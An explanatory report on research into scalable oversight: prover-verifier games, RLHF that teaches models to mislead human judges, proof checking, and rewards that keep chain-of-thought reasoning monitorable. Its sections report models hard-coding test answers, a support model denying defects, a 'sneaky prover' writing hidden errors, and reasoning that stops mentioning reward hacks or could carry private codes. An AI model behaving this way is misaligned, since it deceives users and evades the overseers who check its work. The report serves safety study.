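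The function r must always give a higher reward to a solution that fits the prover's role than to one that does not, and among solutions that fit, it must give a higher reward to those with higher verifier scores. The sneaky role differs from the other only in replacing c with 1 − c, so the sneaky prover is rewarded for being wrong.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 in the OpenAI paper covers a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then makes its best reply. If neither can gain by changing strategy, the outcome is called a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of such an equilibrium.

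The main part of the proof starts from the fact that a perfect verifier would have zero loss. A verifier at equilibrium must therefore also have zero loss, which means that it correctly scores everything it is shown. If it would give some incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium. Similarly, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong could earn more by switching to a correct solution.

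The proof assumes that the provers can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Language models produce outputs with some randomness and can represent only some of these rules. The theorem also does not show that training will find an equilibrium.

A larger gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee legibility, because it puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could accept "45" and reject "36" without reading any working, and the pair would still be complete and sound. The prover needs to explain its answers only if the verifier is weak. The experiment used a weak verifier, but the proof doesn't require one.

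### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were school word problems from a standard collection, plus 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. The researchers split the problems evenly between the prover and the verifier so that the two never trained on the same one.

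Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem, using the answer key to identify the correct ones. In the first round, all the solutions come from the prover as it was before the game. Later rounds also include solutions from the helpful and sneaky provers of earlier rounds.

The prover then trains against the new verifier. It receives a random role and writes a batch of solutions to a problem. If a solution scores above the batch average, its reward is the difference between its score and the average, made negative if the solution doesn't fit the role. Every other solution gets a reward of −1.

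OpenAI illustrates the game with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The scores in the table below are invented, and both roles have the same four solutions so that their rewards are easy to compare.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with clear steps | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
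| 45, with rambling steps | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 75, after one misread relation | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| 36, after writing 5 × 9 = 36 | −1.8 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover earns its highest reward for a clear correct solution, and the sneaky prover for a wrong solution whose error is hard to see. But the helpful prover also gets a higher reward for a persuasive wrong answer (−0.8) than for a rambling correct one (−1), which breaks the theorem's first condition. The researchers chose this reward rule because it worked better in practice. When they tried a reward that put the prover's role first, the two provers quickly settled into different styles, which a verifier can learn to recognise instead of checking the mathematics.

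After each round, the next verifier trains on the wrong solutions that the sneaky prover got past the last one. The old tricks stop working, and the errors become subtler. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024), a sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. One from the third round makes Shawna 15 by multiplying Aliya's age by the wrong number, but does the remaining arithmetic correctly. Another late solution works out how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is to give 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

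### What the game achieved and what it cost

The researchers compared the game with training for correctness alone. During correctness-only training, the prover began to solve each problem several times in different ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. In the game, the helpful prover's solutions stayed coherent, but it got fewer problems right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. This gap of 20 percentage points was the first measured legibility tax. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would mean the model started at about 40%.

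The researchers also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier are easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution without a calculator or scratch paper. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions from correctness-only training as on less optimised ones. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of training. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people.

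The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten judges. The judges caught most of the prover's errors at first but fewer in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

Training also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's compute. With 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they had not tuned the training for every size. The result also fits the weakness in the theorem,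 since a strong verifier needs less explanation.

These results are far from showing that people can supervise models that outperform them. The experiment used one collection of easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and the verifier was given an answer key showing which solutions were correct. The 45-second limit was a poor substitute for a difference in ability, because any of the judges could presumably have solved the problems with a few more minutes, while a person who lacks the knowledge to assess a research result may not be able to do so in a year. The experiment does show that making text checkable for a small model can make it checkable for people, which the researchers had not assumed.

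### Why train a model to mislead?

The obvious alternative to the game is to show people answers and reward the ones they approve of. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a reward model to imitate human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this improves the answers or only makes them look better.

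The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one built for this task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, since a pilot had shown that people mostly check code by writing a few simple tests. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering students to judge the results, allowing 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program.

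| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The trained story model defended wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the tests the judges thought of. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

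The size of these effects is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the text the model was given. The reward model received none of the story. When a model cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it, the model can learn little except how to sound convincing.

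Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward, using the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing correctness. When they kept the newer set-up but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the original effect did not return. They did not repeat the human study or run a corrected version of the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts. They also do not dispute that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people. The story results are therefore poor evidence of how often this happens in normal training, and the programming result needs repeating.

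The dispute helps explain what the sneaky prover is for. No training method can make a judge sound if the judge lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, and when Chandna and colleagues supplied that information, ordinary training improved the answers. The difficult case is between these two, where the judge has the information it needs but some wrong answers can still fool it. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the language model is trained against it, so training reinforces any trick that fools the reward model. In the game, the sneaky prover finds the tricks and the next verifier learns from labelled examples of them, so the helpful prover has less to gain from imitating them.

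This protection is limited because the game corrects the blind spots of the verifier, not those of the people who will read the answers. The pilot suggests that sneaky solutions from later in training fooled people more often. The helpful and sneaky provers are also the same model with different prompts, so a developer who released the helpful prover would release a model whose training included writing errors that people miss.

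### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions people can check. Their prover had to work out the problem and explain its solution in the same text, and a model may solve fewer problems when it has to keep its working easy to follow. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without this constraint and training another to rewrite the solution clearly.

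Kim and Lee did this. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. A translator then learned to turn the solver's output into a solution with the same final answer that a small verifier would accept. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, argued for a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
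| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, as one would expect if the translator only has to keep the solver's answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game did much worse here than in OpenAI's experiments. Kim and Lee note that their version gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test the translations on people, although they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured.

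Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when its answer matches the solver's. This is weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translation need not describe how the solver reached its answer. A reader can still use it to check whether the answer is right, which may be enough for a mathematics problem. But when an agent has to choose between actions, an overseer may also want to know why it chose one of them, and a separately written justification could hide the reason.

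### Problems without an answer key

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier earned more the closer its score came to theirs:

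score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward gives the verifier full marks even if it scores a proof 0 because of an imaginary error at step 4, when the proof actually fails at step 7. To fix this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

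The researchers then trained the proof-writing model against this verifier. About three quarters of the model's reward depended on the proof, and the rest on how accurately it assessed its own work. It therefore got more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and the most for finding and fixing the flaw. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

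The method needs no answer key, but experts still have to grade the first proofs. It also has no sneaky prover. The proof-writing model started as a copy of the verifier, so the two were the same size. In OpenAI's experiment, a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to read. Shao and colleagues measured whether the proofs were correct, but not whether people found them easier to check.

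Labels can also come from Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the individual steps of proofs written in ordinary language. A verifier trained on these labels reads ordinary language and doesn't need Lean. The project labelled 10,634 proofs, and its verifiers did better than verifiers trained the same way on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 labels from people.

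All these methods train a model to do the checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead ask when a person who makes mistakes can safely accept a model's claim. In their scheme, the person makes a series of small checks, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. Suppose that a false claim survives a random check at most half the time, and that the person carries out 2% of checks wrongly. A false claim then passes each check at most 52% of the time. If the model always supplies what the person asks for, the limits are:

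| Checks required | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 3.8% | at least 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.14% | at least 82% |
| 20 | at most 0.0002% | at least 67% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern follows from theorems that Zhang and colleagues prove. More checks improve soundness but reduce completeness, because each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. A long review also tires people, which would raise the 2%. The guarantee holds however good the model is at deceiving people, but only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Some tasks allow such checks. With a conference timetable, for example, a person can pick one requirement at random and compare it with fixed records. Legal advice and business plans have no check this clear. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with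 language models as both prover and verifier. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that a prover was instructed to defend, but whether the answers it accepted were more accurate than the rest depended on the task and the pair of models.

### A proof that people can trust but not yet follow

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had established four things:

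- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written proof checkers accept the proof.

This case comes close to the ideal that the prover-verifier game aims for. A proof checker is a simple program that can test each step of a proof it could never have found. Two of the checkers are mathematically guaranteed never to accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory itself is sound. No trained verifier is sound in this strict sense. People still have to check that the statement being proved means what they think it means, but it is short enough to read.

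The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does very little to help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted two shorter, rewritten editions of the proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and passed the same kinds of checks. The readable edition, meant for people, is roughly four times as long, at about 300,000 lines. Roytburg and colleagues make a similar point about written reasoning, arguing that legibility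 measures based on conciseness overlook thoroughness.

Rubinstein, a mathematician, has also been writing a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up.

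## Can models be trained to keep their written reasoning informative?

Developers can train a model to put more information into its written reasoning, and in early tests this has made models easier to monitor with little or no loss of accuracy. But rewarding reasoning for looking good to an observer can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and their colleagues have tried to avoid this by leaving out the observer and rewarding a chain of thought for how much it helps to predict whatever the model goes on to produce.

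Prover-verifier training improves the solution that a person will read, while this method works on the reasoning written before the solution. That reasoning may be easy to read and still give an overseer almost no useful information.

### How much the reasoning reveals

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, consider a prompt X, the written reasoning Z and the output O. The conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X) is the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who has already read the prompt:

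I(O; Z | X) = average of [log P(O | X, Z) − log P(O | X)]

The first term is the log probability of the output given the prompt and the reasoning, and the second is its log probability given the prompt alone. If the reasoning doesn't change what a reader should expect, the terms are equal and the information is zero.

Suppose half the programs a model writes cheat on their tests. If the model's reasoning mentions cheating exactly when the program cheats, it carries one bit of information, enough to tell whether the program cheats. The reasoning carries no information about cheating if it mentions cheating equally often whether or not the program cheats.

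An overseer usually wants to know one particular thing, Y, about the output, such as whether a program cheats. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information, in nats, that the reasoning Z adds about Y beyond what the prompt X provides. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats about cheating, the monitor gains at most 20 percentage points over one that sees only the prompt.

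They also show that the total information divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The last term is everything the reasoning reveals about the output apart from Y. A chain of thought could reveal a program's variable names and structure but not whether it cheats. Information about the output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for monitoring to work. Even when the relevant information is there, a monitor may be unable to decode it, or may understand it and still judge it wrongly.

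### Turning information into a reward

Nobody can calculate P(O | X) exactly, because that would mean averaging over every chain of thought the model might have written. But common forms of reinforcement learning already have the model attempt each prompt several times, and the other attempts can stand in for the full set. For attempt i out of n, the reward is

reward_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

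Here π is the probability the model assigns to an output, z_i is the reasoning in attempt i, o_i is the output that followed, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from each attempt in the group.

Take an output of one token and four attempts. The output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.3, so

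reward = ln(0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.98

If the output has a probability of 0.3 after each of the four attempts at reasoning, the reward is ln(0.3 / 0.3) = 0. This is true even if the reasoning is clear and sensible, because the output was just as likely after the other three attempts. With four attempts, the reward for one token cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, and it reaches that only if the output is impossible after the other three.

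Anwar and colleagues first added this reward to ordinary training on three tasks with loopholes. The coding task showed the model two of its three tests, so a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to those two. The mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task, translating mathematical statements into Lean, accepted anything that compiled, including statements with no content. The researchers also trained these small models against a monitor to see whether the information reward could offset that pressure.

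With the information reward, the model stopped cheating in the coding task and never started in the mathematics task. It cheated less in the Lean task but did not stop. The monitor stayed accurate in the coding and mathematics tasks, but its results in the Lean task were less clear.

An AI judge also scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how much of the reasoning behind the output appears in the text. After training on the coding task alone, the model's reasoning scored 4.0 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage. Training with both the monitor and the information reward raised coverage to 2.6 and hardly changed legibility. A developer measuring only legibility would have missed the first model's low coverage.

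### Why not reward the monitor for being right?

A more direct method is to reward the model whenever a monitor reads its reasoning and reaches the correct verdict, even if that verdict is unfavourable. A model that cheats therefore earns more if the monitor catches it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025 and got limited and inconsistent gains. This may be because a right-or-wrong signal gives the model little information about how its reasoning should change. The information reward is graded, so a slightly more revealing chain of thought earns slightly more.

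The direct method did better in Anwar and colleagues' February 2026 experiments with loopholes, where it served as an optimistic benchmark. The information reward came close to it in the monitor's final accuracy on the coding and mathematics tasks. This is a good result for the information reward because it used no labels, while the direct method needed labels showing which outputs really were cheating. Developers can supply such labels only for kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and one attraction of written reasoning is that it might reveal a problem nobody was looking for.

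### Weak traces and private codes

In their October 2026 paper, Anwar and colleagues used the information reward in a separate training stage, with no reward for correct answers and no monitor. They also changed the method in two ways.

The researchers focused on the least informative reasoning. Average informativeness can rise because a model's clearest chains of thought become even clearer, while the few that reveal nothing stay the same. Those few may be the ones an overseer most needs to understand. The researchers therefore capped the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so in a group of eight, roughly the top two attempts get the same reward. The model gets no extra reward for improving reasoning that is already among the most informative.

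They also limited how far training could change the output that a given chain of thought leads to. Mutual information measures whether the reasoning predicts the output, regardless of what the words mean. If a model wrote "I will solve this honestly" exactly when it was about to cheat, its reasoning would still carry one full bit of information about the output. A model could in principle earn the reward by inventing a private code like this.

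To make a code expensive, the researchers compare the trained model with the original one. They give both the same prompt and reasoning, and measure how much the probabilities of the outputs differ, using the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1

Suppose the original model followed some piece of reasoning with an honest program 90% of the time and a cheating one 10% of the time. A small drift to 85% and 15% would give a divergence of about 0.03. If the split reversed to 10% honest and 90% cheating, so that the same reasoning usually preceded cheating, the divergence would be 7.1. The researchers' actual budgets were 0.4 to 1 for whole outputs, and training automatically puts more weight on the limit when a model exceeds its budget.

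Without the limit, a model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, its reasoning on them grew from an average of 515 tokens to 1,931, and an AI judge rated that reasoning as less monitorable.

Because the model can still choose different reasoning, training can make it more predictable in two ways. The model can describe what it was going to do anyway, which Anwar and colleagues call revelation, or it can reason differently and do something else, which they call replacement. Replacement explains most of the improvement in one coding model, which had been cheating on its tests. When the researchers gave the original model the trained model's reasoning, it wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own reasoning. The original model already had the ability to write correct programs, and training made it more likely to write the reasoning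 that led to them.

### Restoring reasoning that training had shortened

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the information reward could restore reasoning steps that a length penalty had removed. To remove the steps, they first trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate science questions from GPQA, rewarding correct answers and penalising long responses whenever every attempt at a question was correct. After 200 training steps, they applied the information reward.

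An AI judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, again rated legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, √(legibility × coverage), so a high rating on one cannot fully make up for a low rating on the other. The results below use a divergence budget of 1.

| Test | Model | Median tokens of reasoning | Monitorability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Original | 881 | 3.794 | 50.4% |
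| | Compressed | 261 | 3.480 | 44.3% |
| | Recovered | 384 | 3.657 | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (questions across 14 subjects) | Original | 258 | 3.958 | 78.6% |
| | Compressed | 89 | 3.872 | 75.5% |
| | Recovered | 119 | 3.908 | 76.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Original | 2,646 | 3.869 | 77.9% |
| | Compressed | 1,255 | 3.628 | 58.8% |
| | Recovered | 1,637 | 3.685 | 64.2% |

On GPQA, training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. The training used only GPQA questions, so MMLU-Pro and AIME show how well the effect carries over. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42.4% of the loss, and on AIME only 23.6%, while keeping 72.5% of the savings.

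For example, one MMLU-Pro question asks which of ten statements about neural networks is true. The compressed model wrote that many were false, picked the right one and stopped. The recovered model chose the same answer but also went through the alternatives, which gives a monitor specific claims to check. Among other things, it noted that networks can handle non-linear relationships and can train on small amounts of data.

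Accuracy rose on all three tests during recovery but did not return to its original level. Compression caused the larger loss, lowering the model's accuracy on AIME by 19 percentage points.

The effect is smaller than the percentages make it sound. On GPQA, compression lowered the score by 0.31 on a four-point scale, and recovery raised it by 0.18. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the same reasoning, both found improvements of about 0.19, so the gain does not depend on one judge.

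A cruder method, rewarding the model for each token of reasoning as well as for correct answers, also did well. It recovered about 70% of the lost monitorability on AIME but kept only 44% of the saving in tokens. The information reward uses tokens more efficiently, but this experiment alone does not show that information matters more than length.

Better evidence comes from two models whose reasoning had stopped mentioning their misconduct. One was the cheating coding model. After the new training, the share of its programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheating caught by a monitor that read only its reasoning rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of programs to 17%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length produced reasoning just as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

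The other was a customer-support model that denied product defects. In cases with a defect, its denial rate fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

### Models with nothing to repair

The information reward had little room to improve the original GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored close to 4. On GPQA, its score rose from 3.794 to 3.844, while its reasoning became 44% longer. Accuracy changed little on GPQA (from 50.4% to 49.6%) and MMLU-Pro (from 78.6% to 79.0%), and rose by about 3 points on AIME.

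After training, the model's reasoning was sometimes more careful. When asked for the three lowest energies of four particles in a box, the original model calculated a state with 18 units of energy, then left it out and gave 20 as the third-lowest. The trained model made the same calculation, placed 18 between 15 and 20, and corrected its answer.

Anwar and colleagues found larger gains when monitors predicted whether a model would comply with a harmful request. They trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on three collections of such requests. A monitor then read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether its answer would be safe. The table gives the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

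| Requests | Original model | Paid for length | Paid for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 64.7% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 61.4% | 69.8% |

The reasoning became shorter on all three, so longer reasoning cannot explain the improvement. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations instead of its text also became more accurate. Unsafe answers became less common on HarmBench and StrongREJECT and stayed about as common on SORRY-Bench.

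Much of the gain on HarmBench came from removing false alarms. Partway through its reasoning, the original model often planned to comply with a request, but then gave a safe answer. Before training, such plans appeared in 69% of the partial chains of thought that preceded safe answers, compared with 24% after training. The monitor's false-alarm rate fell from 54% to 24%.

### Informative is not the same as faithful

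Reasoning can predict an output perfectly without explaining it. For example, a model might choose answer B because of a hint in the prompt, then write a derivation of B that leaves out the hint. If the hint leads every attempt to B, the information reward for all of them is close to zero, whether or not they mention the hint. If the hint leads only some attempts to B, the derivation earns a reward because it makes B predictable. Neither case requires the model to report why it chose B.

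Anwar and colleagues looked for signs that their training had nevertheless improved faithfulness. Using Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance, they cut the reasoning short and recorded how much the outcome changed. Causal importance rose sixfold in the coding model and almost threefold in the customer-support model. Another AI judge found that the coding model's programs matched its stated plans 79% of the time, up from 7%.

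Causal importance did not improve on the harmful requests, and on HarmBench it fell by almost two thirds. The monitor became better at predicting the model's answers even as the reasoning influenced them less. This helps an overseer block harmful answers, but it is much less useful for finding out what led to them.

The reward does little by itself to favour real reasoning over a bare answer. In a test on 50 science questions, the researchers replaced a trained model's reasoning with a copy of its final answer. The copy scored 0.103 and the original reasoning 0.100, a difference well within the margin of error. They suspect the model keeps reasoning because of habits from earlier training, perhaps helped by the limit on divergence. About a third of the coding model's chains of thought contained a copy of the program, but when the researchers deleted the copies, the monitor still caught 35.6%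 of the cheating.

A model that knows about the reward might exploit it more. In a February 2026 paper, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described what the evaluator was rewarding. An AI judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of responses, but when the prompt mentioned that predictable answers would score well, the share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimated information rose by 26%. The researchers do not regard that 26% rise as meaningful, but it looks large enough to be a concern if a developer uses the estimate to track progress.

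The October paper also measured chain-of-thought controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions restricting what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has warned that this ability could make safety tests too optimistic. After adjustment for length, the original GPT-OSS-120B complied 3% of the time, the compressed model 6%, and the recovered models 6% to 7%. The information reward neither noticeably increased this ability nor reversed the increase that came with compression. Anwar and colleagues state that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not manipulate its reasoning. Training without feedback from a monitor only avoids giving the model a particular monitor to evade.

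The recovery scores also depend on the opinions of AI judges. Three judges can agree because they share a weakness, and their agreement doesn't show that a person would find the reasoning easier to use. The coding, customer-support and harmful-request experiments are more convincing because they compare a monitor's predictions with what the model did, although those monitors were also AI models.

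### Should developers train on written reasoning at all?

Leading developers mostly try to compute rewards without access to the chain of thought. Some of the clearest evidence for this policy comes from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company examined a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward had access to the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reward had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

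OpenAI's results were less alarming. It discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant, but found no clear loss of monitorability. The company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that enough optimisation pressure would make reasoning less monitorable. The amount of pressure may explain why the two companies' results differ. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that including a monitor in the reward could make agents both more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation was light.

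However, leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee that it stays informative. In two of the three February tasks, monitors became much less accurate even when Anwar and colleagues rewarded only success at the task. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests of unreleased models, several properties that monitors depend on are already weakening. A commentary on GPT-6 Astra, *astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that reading a model's chain of thought will probably never be easier than it is now. If that is right, leaving the reasoning alone can at best slow the decline.

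*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a summary of the October research, proposes that developers keep monitors out of the reward and add a separate training stage that rewards informative reasoning. This answers the objection to grading reasoning for its appearance, since no judge's approval enters the reward. A more general objection to putting any pressure on the reasoning still applies, because the new reward also changes what the model writes, and researchers have less experience with how it fails.

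The October experiments did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning or determined attempts at evasion. A developer could run the new stage last, but would then have to check the gains again after every update. The method is also less practical for agents, because the reward depends on scoring each output against several alternative chains of thought, and sampling and scoring those alternatives takes more compute when a task has many steps.

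## Can the inside of a model be built so that people understand it?

Researchers have built small models in which a person can trace a simple task connection by connection, and a larger model that divides each prediction into contributions from concepts, some of which have labels. Neither result comes close to making a leading model understandable. The traceable models are extremely expensive to train, and the larger model's breakdown covers only the last step of its computation and includes concepts without labels.

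Both projects avoid a weakness of written reasoning. A chain of thought, however informative, is only an output of the computation inside the network. Interpretability researchers usually try to reverse-engineer that computation after training. The alternative is to constrain the network during training so that there is less to reverse-engineer.

### Why neurons rarely match concepts

Finding out what each neuron, or processing unit, responds to is usually not enough to understand an ordinary language model, because one neuron responds to many unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns, with each concept spread across several neurons.

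Here is an invented network that stores three concepts in two neurons:

| Active concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later parts of the network can still tell the concepts apart. To detect tax, they calculate −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, which gives about 1 for tax and −0.5 for each of the other two. If cooking and tax are active together, each scores only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few concepts are active at once. No single label fits neuron 1, because it changes whenever any of the three concepts is active.

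One common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that the model was never trained to compute with those features. They cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. A simpler tool, the probe, is a classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations, but it can succeed even if the model never uses that information.

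### Removing most of the connections

Giving a network very few connections limits how much it can mix concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models, trained at OpenAI, in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

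The training is mostly ordinary, but after each update the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a full network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. All the models learned from Python code.

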